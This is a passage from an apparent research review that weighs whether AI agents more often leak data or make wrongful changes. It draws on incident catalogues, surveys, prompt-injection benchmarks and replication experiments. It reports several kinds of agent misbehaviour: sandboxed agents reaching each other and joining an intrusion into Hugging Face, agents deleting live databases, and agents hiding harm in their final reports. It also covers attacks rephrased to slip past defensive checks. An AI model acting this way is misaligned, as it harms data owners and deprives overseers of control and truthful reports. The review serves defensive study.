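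A company can delete a published screenshot but can't tell who had already saved it. A screenshot of an ordinary settings page may never harm anyone, but in a tally it counts as one leak, the same as a screenshot of an unreleased product.

### The Australian health portals

An OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began an investigation in September 2026. Wang and colleagues mention statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance, but they cite a Guardian headline saying that the agent "hacked" a healthcare database. This could be the most serious leak in this group if the agent saw patient records, which could reveal people's illnesses, or a fairly minor one if it saw only statistical totals.

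Accounts of what the agent could do give just as little detail. In reconstructing the incident, Wang and colleagues assumed that the agent had a web browser with a saved sign-in to a restricted area. They mention no attacker. If their reconstruction is right, the agent could get in with the saved sign-in and didn't need a stolen password.

This was a confidentiality failure because the agent reached information it wasn't allowed to see. The government had nothing to restore, but it could close the route and try to establish what the agent had read or copied and where any copies went. If the records were about people, where any copies went matters more to those people than the repair of the portal.

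### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

To test how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have isolated them from one another and from the outside world. The agents could run commands and look for weaknesses. According to Wang and colleagues, the outside evaluator METR later read the agents' messages and transcripts.

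Some agents with an unsolvable task looked for a way to cheat and found that they could reach other agents. One set up a message board, and the first message there was a request for help with the task. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that, over a weekend, the agents accessed internal datasets and service credentials and moved into several groups of its servers.

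This incident can be classified as an attack or an accident, depending on whose view is used. For OpenAI it was an accident, because no person directed the agents, which were still working on their test. But Hugging Face's staff were dealing with a break-in and had to respond as they would to criminals.

Confidentiality and integrity both failed at Hugging Face. Its datasets and credentials were exposed, and outsiders ran unauthorised actions on its servers. Wang and colleagues report no deleted data. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but its engineers also had to establish what the intruders had done on each server, which is slow work even if they had done nothing. The leaked datasets may have been a little easier to contain than usual, because the agents ran on a known company's systems, where OpenAI could look for copies and delete them.

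The incident partly supports the view that wrongful actions lead to leaks, since the agents left their assigned limits before they reached anyone's data. But an intruder who has found credentials can often use them to go further, so after the first few steps it is hard to tell which kind of failure caused the other.

### A Swedish series and a failed backup

In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted an entire finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition, weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had let an agent onto its server and that nobody could recover the files (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

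The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and moved the premiere to the following year. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues treat this as the finding of the broadcaster's investigation and record the original story as contradicted by its source. Landymore points out that Lindqvist's statement doesn't rule out someone having made the mistake while using an AI tool. The evidence still favours human error, and it would be wrong to list this as a case of an agent deleting data on its own.

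Nobody has reported an attacker, but the deletion was a loss of integrity whoever caused it. Lindqvist described the failed backup as the big problem. The company hadn't tested it, which is an ordinary failure and not specific to AI. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but they have to repeat months of work.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "none" in the second column means that the accounts describe a mistake, and "none reported" that they leave the question open.

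| Case | Attacker | What failed | What the owner got back | Reliability of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None | Integrity | The data, probably within a day or so | Good, except on who restored it |
| DataTalks.Club | None | Integrity, availability | The database, after 24 hours | Good; the owner's own timeline |
| PocketOS | None | Integrity, availability | All the data, about three days later | Good, but early and late reports conflict |
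| Personal website, July 2026 | None | Integrity | Most of the content, some of it by rebuilding | Fair; one developer's post |
| 48,218 files | None reported | Integrity | Unclear | Weak; the post is gone |
| Wallet transfer | None | Integrity | No repayment reported | Fair; the sums differ |
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Confidentiality, in a demonstration | Nothing to recover | Good; no documented victim |
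| Screenshots | None | Confidentiality | Control of the originals, but not of any copies | Fair; few details |
| Australian health portals | None reported | Confidentiality | Nothing to restore; the government is investigating | Thin; unclear what the agent saw |
| Hugging Face | No person directed the agents | Confidentiality, integrity | Credentials are replaceable; the datasets' secrecy is not | Good on events, thin on repair |
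| Swedish series | None reported | Integrity | Raw footage, but not the finished season | Disputed; the broadcaster blames human error |

The fourth column of the table suggests that deletions are easier to repair than leaks. Four of the owners who lost a database recovered all or most of it. That share is not a reliable guide to other cases, because these ones became public through victims who wrote about them and journalists who found them striking. A company that restored a folder in five minutes had no reason to publish anything, and one that lost everything or leaked its customers' data may have preferred to keep quiet.

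We also can't tell from these cases how often such accidents happen. Five deletions in a thousand uses of agents on live databases would be alarming, but five in a billion would be much less so. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their far larger registry, which records public reports but not how many agents are in use or how often they run without trouble.

The list also leaves out errors that go unnoticed for a long time, such as the wrong quantities in the invented pharmacy's orders, which went unnoticed for 40 days. These may be the hardest integrity failures to repair. The wrongful changes on the list are deletions and one enormous payment, which people tend to notice the same day. Errors like the pharmacy's may be rare, or they may be in company records now. Case reports can't be used to determine which, because people can only report the mistakes they find. Nor can they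 be used to determine how common unnoticed leaks are.

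## What incident catalogues and surveys show

Catalogues are more informative than single case reports because they contain hundreds of incidents sorted by the same rules. Neither source can give an accident rate, but catalogues show which kinds of harm become public and how that harm compares with the attacks researchers demonstrate.

### Real harm and demonstrated attacks

Wang and colleagues built the catalogue behind the 72 real-world cases as part of the ROGUE-AI project. They searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account. Of the 253 incidents they found, 168 were correct as recorded and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

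Of the 244 verified incidents, the study kept the 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. This excludes failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, so a leak like ChatGPT's in 2023, which came from a server bug, would not count. The exclusion makes sense in a study of what agents do, but companies that use agents can suffer such leaks too.

The 199 consist of 72 cases of harm in the wild, 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 incidents from vendors' evaluations and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports. Of the 89 demonstrations, 76 used prompt injection, and their results look very different from the harm in the wild.

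| | Harm in the wild | Demonstrated prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 72 | 76 |
| Cases with an attacker | 10 | All, with researchers in the role |
| Cases of prompt injection | 2 | 76 |
| Data disclosed | 10 | 44 |
| Data lost, or systems changed without permission | 32 data losses | 27 unauthorised changes |
| Other results | 30, including 10 containment breaches | 5 |

Part of the difference comes from how cases enter each group. Researchers choose what to demonstrate. They can prove a flaw safely by making an assistant send invented data to their own server, whereas wiping a customer's disk would cause the damage they are warning about. Demonstrations would therefore lean towards leaks even if criminals preferred to destroy things. Harm in the wild is recorded only if somebody notices it and writes about it, which favours deletions.

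Only two of the 72 cases involved prompt injection, so filters that look for planted instructions could have stopped very little of the documented harm. The low count is much weaker evidence that prompt injection is harmless in practice, because criminals may not use it much yet, or they may be using it to steal data from people who haven't noticed.

Data losses and unauthorised changes together now outnumber leaks by three to one, but that lead could almost disappear if attackers adopted the methods researchers have demonstrated. If each of the 76 demonstrated injections harmed one real victim, leaks would rise from 10 to 54, while data losses and unauthorised changes would total at least 59.

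For now, most of the documented harm comes from plain mistakes. In 23 of the 72 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy. In 21, it took a high-impact step that a company would normally limit or require confirmation for. Ten agents went beyond their task, and seven broke an explicit instruction.

Language models did most of this sorting. Two models from different vendors labelled each incident, and a third settled any differences. Agreement between the first two ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the label, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a model labelled the 72 cases afresh, its labels differed from the originals in six cases on whether an attacker was involved. Even if all six did involve an attacker, 56 of the 72 would not. Neither this check nor an author's reading of 30 random incidents covered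 the type of harm, so the split between 32 data losses and 10 disclosures is less well tested.

### A registry with more attackers

Kumar and colleagues found a different balance in their Agent Incident Registry of September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to produce 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards. In 336 of these, a generative system (one built on a language model or something similar) acted by itself. Of those, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

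| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw that somebody reported to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The 24% depends mostly on how many reported flaws and demonstrations the registry contains, so it doesn't measure the chance that a failing agent hurts somebody. Excluding one prolific research website, Embrace the Red, removes 75 records, none of which involve realized harm, and raises the share to 31%.

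The registry also weakens the finding that harm rarely involves an attacker. Only 34 of its 81 harmful cases (42%) were failures without an attacker, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. Different rules probably explain much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a category for misuse of agents, while Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and count attack campaigns separately from their 72 cases. The narrower catalogue is more relevant to a company worried about accidents with its own agents, while the registry is more useful for judging how much harm agents do in total.

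Kumar and colleagues don't separate leaks from wrongful changes in their published totals. They also left reversibility and financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources gave enough detail. This is a serious gap, since the argument about integrity depends heavily on what owners can repair.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. It covers 695 incidents from two public databases, neither of which records whether anyone could undo the outcome. The paper sorts the incidents by what went wrong between the person and the system, so chatbots that posed as therapists appear alongside a deleted database. The 695 incidents also can't be divided into leaks and wrongful changes.

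Two of the twelve groups relate to repair. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42, the people affected could not get the error properly corrected. Among the 242 incidents in which the system did most of the work on its own, the numbers were 38 and 20. In one of those 20, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place.

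These figures are probably too low, because a news report may not mention whether the repair worked. The search also missed some relevant incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the 2,775 passed-over records would contain about 230 relevant ones.

### Collections by vendors

Companies that sell AI or security products have published catalogues too. The Orca AI Incident Archive, run by the makers of a gateway for AI models, has 354 records, according to TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). They include 138 accidents, 85 research items and 70 policy items, such as new rules. Of the 354 records, 127 involve confirmed harm. These categories don't distinguish a leak from a deletion, so the archive is more useful as a list of cases to look up than as evidence for ranking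 kinds of failure.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) lists 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of a service or of physical equipment, 23 silent integrity failures (such as invented records that an agent passed off as real), 22 exposures of data or secrets, and 19 cases of financial harm. In another 59 cases, an agent exceeded its permissions, often without clear damage. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data protection software company Cyera, used a language model to sort more than 7,200 public records and then reviewed the results by hand.

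These numbers need checking. Halamish and Tokarev report 344 verified cases, 188 of which did direct harm without an attacker, but the categories add up to 218. They list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000, but these look like versions of one story. Their largest exposure, 3.7 million customer records at Sears, seems to have come from a publicly accessible database, not from an agent's actions. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although its hosting company later recovered all of it.

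Deletions outnumber exposures by three to one here, and data losses also outnumber disclosures in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both teams worked from public reports and included famous cases such as Replit's.

### If deletion counts as lost availability

The finding that integrity failures outnumber leaks depends on the federal definition of integrity, which covers deletions. The table shows how both collections change if deletions count as availability failures instead, as they do under the EDPB's definition. The table leaves out Halamish and Tokarev's permission cases, which often had no clear result, and their financial cases, which mix trading losses with runaway bills.

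| Collection | Property | Deletion as lost integrity | Deletion as lost availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Integrity | At least 32 | At most 30 |
| | Availability | At most 30 | At least 32 |
| | Confidentiality | At least 10 | At least 10 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Integrity | 88 | 23 |
| | Availability | 30 | 95 |
| | Confidentiality | 22 | 22 |

In the vendor's collection, integrity failures outnumber leaks by four to one under the first definition but are nearly equal to them under the second, at 23 to 22. Someone using the European definition could reasonably conclude from the same cases that availability is the main problem with agents. Under either definition, though, the agents in these two collections destroyed or disrupted things far more often than they leaked information, which is a safer summary of the evidence than "integrity comes first".

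### What the catalogues miss

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the website for Kumar and colleagues' records, carries the warning "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Coding agents account for 67 of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, more than any other kind of agent, including 21 of the 25 wrong-target cases. Programmers use agents heavily, but they also report faults on public websites, while a hospital whose booking agent cancels the wrong appointment will probably deal with it internally.

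News reports also favor dramatic failures, such as a database that disappears in nine seconds, over less striking ones, such as a slightly wrong price list. Most safety failures in coding tools never make the news. A study by Hasan and Biswas, cited by Wang and colleagues, found 547 of them in 16,586 problem reports about these tools on GitHub.

The registry also counts each incident once, whatever its size, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims and a single deleted folder are one record each. The leaks in particular vary greatly in severity. The incident involving Australian health portals could have been grave, but *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agent is not believed to have reached any personal medical information.

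Breach-notification laws could make leaks look more common than they are. These laws concern personal data, so a company may have to report a leak of customer records but need not report that an agent wiped its source code. Kumar and colleagues cite a public database of ordinary data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its contents. The effect is probably smaller in catalogues of agent incidents, which rely more on posts by researchers and victims.

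Unnoticed and unreported incidents have the opposite effect, which is probably larger. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that companies badly under-report exposed secrets. A company may fix the problem quickly and see no reason to mention it, or it may never notice. Small alterations may also go unnoticed or unreported, which helps explain why their collection has 65 deletions and only 23 silent failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* carries a similar caution that companies may have failed to report, or even to catch, much more severe incidents.

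A rough calculation from Wang and colleagues' totals suggests that leaks are more common than deletions if a leak is less than about a third as likely to become public. Nobody has measured this relative likelihood, but a third is plausible. The catalogues therefore support the claim that wrongful changes do more harm than leaks only for harm that people have noticed and published.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it. This is some reason to doubt their totals, and claims about how fast incidents are multiplying, because a seller of such products benefits when agents look dangerous. It is less clear that the seller would benefit from a particular ratio of deletions to leaks. Wang and colleagues, who work at a university, also found a steep rise in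 incidents without an attacker, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, though wider use of agents could account for the whole increase.

### What security managers have seen

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran one of the four surveys in the table below. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Pogorelec, and DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describe the others. Each survey had a sponsor that sells security or management software and so had an interest in alarming answers.

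| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one incident related to AI agents in the past year | 65% |
| Enterprise Management Associates, in Mascellino | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Agents acting outside their intended scope | 65% |
| Gravitee, in DIGIT | Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US | A "security or privacy incident" related to agents in the past year | 52% |
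| Trellix, in Pogorelec | Trellix | 600 heads of security at companies with over 1,000 employees | An insider incident in the past year with a link to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |

The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the range from 52% to 95%. Trellix counted any link between an autonomous system and an insider incident, and Pogorelec points out that the result doesn't show how many were serious. The headline 65% in the Cequence survey combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable impact with the 35.6% who had caught a near-miss in time, so more than half of the companies in that 65% had apparently suffered no material harm. The Cloud Security Alliance itself got a lower figure in a survey for another sponsor, Zenity, where 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

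Gravitee's 52% can't be used for the ranking because its phrase "security or privacy incident" covers both leaks and wrongful actions. Oddly, according to DIGIT, 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, more than the share who had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Some may have been thinking of earlier years, or of incidents that an agent didn't cause.

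Only the survey for Token Security breaks down the consequences, and their order is the reverse of that in the catalogues. Of the respondents who had an incident, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. Claw Times, citing Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, also lists unintended actions in business processes (41%) and service delays (31%).

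None of these five consequences is deletion or alteration of data. A manager whose agent had wiped a database might have chosen disruption, unintended actions or both, so integrity failures are split across several answers, while leaks are covered by one. "Exposure" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an outsider copied the customer list, or only that an outsider could briefly have found it, which would not count as realized harm. No respondent reported an incident without material business impact, which suggests either that respondents forgot trivial incidents or that they defined impact broadly.

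Still, if companies keep leaks quiet, that would also explain why the anonymous survey found more leaks than public reports did. The survey can't show whether secrecy or wording is the cause. But the difference is a good reason not to assume that the catalogues' three-to-one ratio holds inside companies.

### What security managers fear

Data leaks also rank first in recent surveys of concerns about AI. In the World Economic Forum's outlook for 2025, 47% of respondents named attackers' growing capabilities as their top concern about generative AI and 22% named data leaks, but in the 2026 edition leaks moved to the top. The security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders in 2026, and 92% were concerned about the effect of agents on security. Their most common worry about AI at work was exposure of sensitive data, at 61%, followed closely by breaches of regulations, according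 to the Cloud Security Alliance, which published the results.

Both surveys covered generative AI in general, including employees pasting confidential documents into a chatbot. A manager can reasonably fear that most and still think that an agent with server access is more likely to break something than to leak data. The high ranking of regulatory breaches suggests another reason to fear leaks. A leak of personal data can bring a fine and a public notice, whereas a company can often restore a deleted folder without outsiders finding out. Fear of leaks may therefore reflect the harm they do to the company more than how often agents cause them.

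Silent alterations are hard for managers to report. In the Cequence survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days. In Gravitee's, only one in eight could fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier. If an agent had been entering wrong quantities in a pharmacy's orders for those 30 days, most of these managers would have had no reliable way to find out from their records before answering the survey.

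## What controlled experiments show

Surveys and catalogues include only the failures that someone noticed. In a simulation, software can record every file an agent deletes and every message it sends, so researchers can see leaks as easily as deletions. They can also remove one suspected cause and run the agent again, which is impossible with a real accident.

### Rebuilding real incidents

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in their catalogue this way, some more than once, for a total of 108 replications. Language models wrote the replications, and a model from another vendor reviewed each one. The replications used invented data and no real services. After each session, ordinary code checked the files, accounts and sent mail for harm. It did not use the agent's own report, which could be misleading. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out the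 harm or denied it.

Nearly every replication has a matched control, with the same task and tools but without the one hazard that the original report blamed. The effect of the hazard on a model M is then

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm and H is the hazard. "Do" means that the experimenters put the hazard in or take it out themselves. They estimate each probability by the share of sessions that end in harm.

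In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search in a demo app during a code freeze. The hazard is that the app's tests use the live database and recreate its table of executives on every run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command does no damage. Across five current models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. The estimate is τ ≈ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which supports the report's claim that the shared database caused the loss.

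Models differ widely around this average. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further sessions with the hazard or in 30 without it, so its estimate is zero, although its true rate with the hazard could still be as high as about 6%. Replit is unusual in this respect, because over the whole set, differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates and differences between models explain only 2%.

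This kind of comparison depends on a good control, so Wang and colleagues ran a scripted reckless agent through each replication. The agent had to cause harm with the hazard present and none without it. Seven successful replications still did not have a clean control, for example because the control also lacked the path by which the harm happened.

### How often the harm came back

The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes runs with older or weaker models and replications that they revised after a first failure. In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications.

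The table gives the lowest and highest rate among the five models for each cause. It leaves out two causes with only two replications each.

| What the original report blamed | Replications | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious or altered add-on | 13 | 49–73% |
| A high-impact step that nobody had limited or checked | 19 | 29–44% |
| An agent that went beyond its task | 9 | 21–45% |
| The wrong target | 10 | 17–21% |
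| Planted instructions | 43 | 0–28% |
| An agent that broke an explicit instruction | 8 | 0–30% |
| Invented facts | 4 | 0–20% |

Replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with planted instructions for all five models, although the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only one percentage point. This fits the catalogue, where most real harm had no attacker. But malicious add-ons, which also involve an attacker, caused the most harm. When all attacks are counted together, they caused more harm than accidents for three of the five models. In repeated runs, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in 28 of 30 sessions. It also sent mail in 30 of 30 sessions through a server that secretly copied in a stranger, but any agent that sends mail through such a server causes that leak, so the result is weak evidence about the model.

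These rates are sorted by cause, but 15 replications that Wang and colleagues ran at least 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna can be roughly split by security property. Eight end in a wrongful change, and the model repeated four of them. In another four, the agent reads or sends data that it shouldn't, and the model repeated all four. Fifteen hand-picked cases can't establish which failure is more likely, but they don't support the idea that current agents make wrongful changes more readily than they leak data.

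The four wrongful changes that GPT-5.6-luna never repeated include the most famous ones, the Replit deletion and the oversized wallet transfer. Models still failed in less obvious situations. Apple's iCloud can move a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent tidying a folder loses the files if it copies the placeholders and deletes the originals. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this every time, even inside the coding products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The same two products did no harm in 54 sessions replicating nine other destructive incidents.

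Newer models may do better. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

### Warnings, approval and data tracking

Wang and colleagues then took the replications that each model had repeated most often and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
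| The user restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names a safe way to do the job | 17–60% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit rebuild, the last kind of note warns that the tests drop the production database. Such warnings work surprisingly well for a line of text, but somebody has to know about the hazard to write one. An owner who knew about it would do better to run the tests on a separate database.

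In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, but the agent did not identify it as a danger in its text before the harmful step in any of the 164. In 37 of the 98 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model usually took the harmful step again even when shown a warning just before it.

Agents often broke rules in the prompt in another experiment too. To recreate the start of the Hugging Face incident, Wang and colleagues gave half the agents in a group a task they couldn't finish without a missing key. A configuration file mentioned a message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for it there. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 still posted.

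Controls outside the model did much better. The five models caused no harm in 135 sessions where a simulated user had to confirm actions, or in 141 sessions with data-flow tracking. Simpler checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions, let harm through in 26 of 730 sessions. When Wang and colleagues changed the form of the harmful action to get round these simpler checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. For instance, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed the same balances in an attachment. Similar variants succeeded against data-flow tracking in 3 of 62 sessions.

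The perfect score for confirmation is weak evidence that it would work as well with real users, because the simulated user approves only what the task asked for and never gets tired. Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, read his agent's plan to destroy the cloud setup and let it go ahead. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence, though the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without.

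Wang and colleagues took each defence from an incident's report or the vendor's fix, so they tested data-flow tracking where somebody already had reason to think it would help. Its score doesn't show that tracking would stop a mistaken deletion, and checks like those in FIDES let such deletions through.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Twelve replications rebuilt published attacks, including EchoLeak, on real products, and the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The planted instructions probably had so little effect because many of the attacks were old. When Wang and colleagues revised eight of the attacks and ran them again, five succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

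Older benchmarks have the same weakness. InjecAgent, from 2024, puts hostile text into the results that tools return. According to Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, its cases cover both direct harm and theft of private data, so it separated the two early on. But it has no simulated world that changes as the agent acts, so it can't show what a wrongful action changes. AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, added such a world the same year.

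The comparison in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that AgentDojo could not test agents that write software or operate a computer through its screen. AgentDojo also did not score whether an attack stayed hidden from the user. InjecAgent had the same two gaps. Because both benchmarks build their test cases around attacks, neither could measure an accident like Replit's.

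Their attacks were also fixed, while a real attacker can try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested this partly by inviting people to write their own attacks for AgentDojo's tasks. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer. They planted text in copies of a forum, a chat service and a shared drive, and grouped 24 attack goals by whether they targeted confidentiality, integrity or availability. In full runs, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6.

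A leak takes more steps than a deletion in this test. After reading a web page and finding a file on the computer, the agent must post the file back to the web, whereas a deletion is finished once the agent reaches the file. Liao and colleagues also found that agents attempted more attacks than they completed. If leaks succeed less often in a test like this, the reason may be that the agent failed partway through the steps, in which case a more capable agent would leak more.

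Xiong and colleagues ran 50 of these cases against newer models. The benchmark's fixed text succeeded in 4% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. A program that learned from its failed attacks raised those rates to 24% and 28%, respectively. Part of the rise comes from allowing up to ten attempts per case, but real attackers can also retry. Wang and colleagues' low figures for planted instructions therefore apply to known attacks and probably understate what a patient attacker could do.

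Xiong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, the same rule used in the AgentDojo contest. Under this rule, an attack that wipes the disk and leaves the user's task undone counts as a failed attack. That makes sense for studying attacks that users won't notice, but it undercounts sabotage.

### Leaks against wrongful actions

Few experiments report leaks and wrongful actions separately. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) does, using very small tests. In one, the model reads material containing a secret from another customer's records, and repeating the secret counts as a leak. In another, a tool's output contains an instruction to use a forbidden tool. The paper tests several defences on two models.

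| Defence | Leaks | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 94% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 56% | 69% |
| Removing records the user may not see | 0% | 100% |
| Removing forbidden tools from what the model reads | 19% | 0% |
| Several defences together | 0% | 0% |

The gap between 19% and 94% favors putting integrity first, but it is weak evidence about current agents. Both models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, are tiny, and each figure comes from 16 runs. Also, merely naming the tool counted as taking the forbidden action, and no tool ran.

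The rows for single defences are more useful because the explanation for their results doesn't depend on the model's size. Removing the forbidden tools ended the wrongful actions but left the leaks unchanged, because the model revealed the secret in its ordinary answer, which needs no special tool. This limits the causal claim, since restricting what an agent can do protects secrets only if they would have leaked through one of the restricted actions. For example, a support agent that can read every customer's file and answers whoever writes to it can leak that information in its replies.

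*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 invented workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The results for leaks and forbidden actions depended on how the attacker reached the agent.

| Result | Attacker talks to the agent | Attacker plants text | All attempts |
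|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of private information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |

Attackers who talked to the agent caused leaks nearly twice as often as forbidden actions. When attackers used planted text, forbidden actions were more common than leaks. At these rates, the two would be equally common if about a third of attempts used planted text. A company might therefore worry more about leaks if its agent mostly chats with customers, and more about wrongful actions if its agent mostly reads strangers' documents. The difference is modest in both cases, and some of it may come from harder or easier tasks, since the organisers chose the scenarios.

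In a later competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, all using planted text. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the 2025 ones, but they are poor evidence of how much models had improved, because the requirement to stay hidden made success harder. The published totals don't separate leaks from wrongful actions.

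Controlled experiments help with the question of repair because they show how often an agent's reply hides a harmful action, and an owner has to notice an error before the clean copies expire. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its reply did not reveal it in roughly half of the cases, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user could undo that with one click, but would have no reason to until the deadline had passed.

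Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action they had to trigger, while most real attackers would have to guess.

### Mistakes in reading and in changing things

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary mistakes that agents make while looking something up with those they make while changing something. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The study compared each run with a successful one and separately counted the state-changing steps, such as cancelling a booking, and the read-only steps that the agent had added or left out. A logistic regression then estimated how much each deviation multiplied the odds of success.

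| Model and setting | One state-changing step too many or too few | One read-only step too many or too few |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

If Claude Sonnet 4 normally completes 80% of a set of airline tasks, its odds of completing one are 4 to 1. One wrong state-changing step multiplies those odds by 0.04, lowering the completion rate to about 14%, while one unnecessary lookup multiplies them by 0.81, lowering it only to about 76%.

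The scoring makes these huge effects nearly inevitable. τ-bench decides whether a task succeeded by comparing the final database with the correct one. Unlike an extra cancellation, an extra lookup can't change the database. If an agent opened the wrong passenger's file and read the details aloud to a stranger, the database would still be correct. The experiment therefore shows that wrongful changes ruin tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about how they compare with leaks. Cuadron and colleagues also counted steps without checking their contents, so a single refund to the wrong customer instead of the right one would not register as a deviation.

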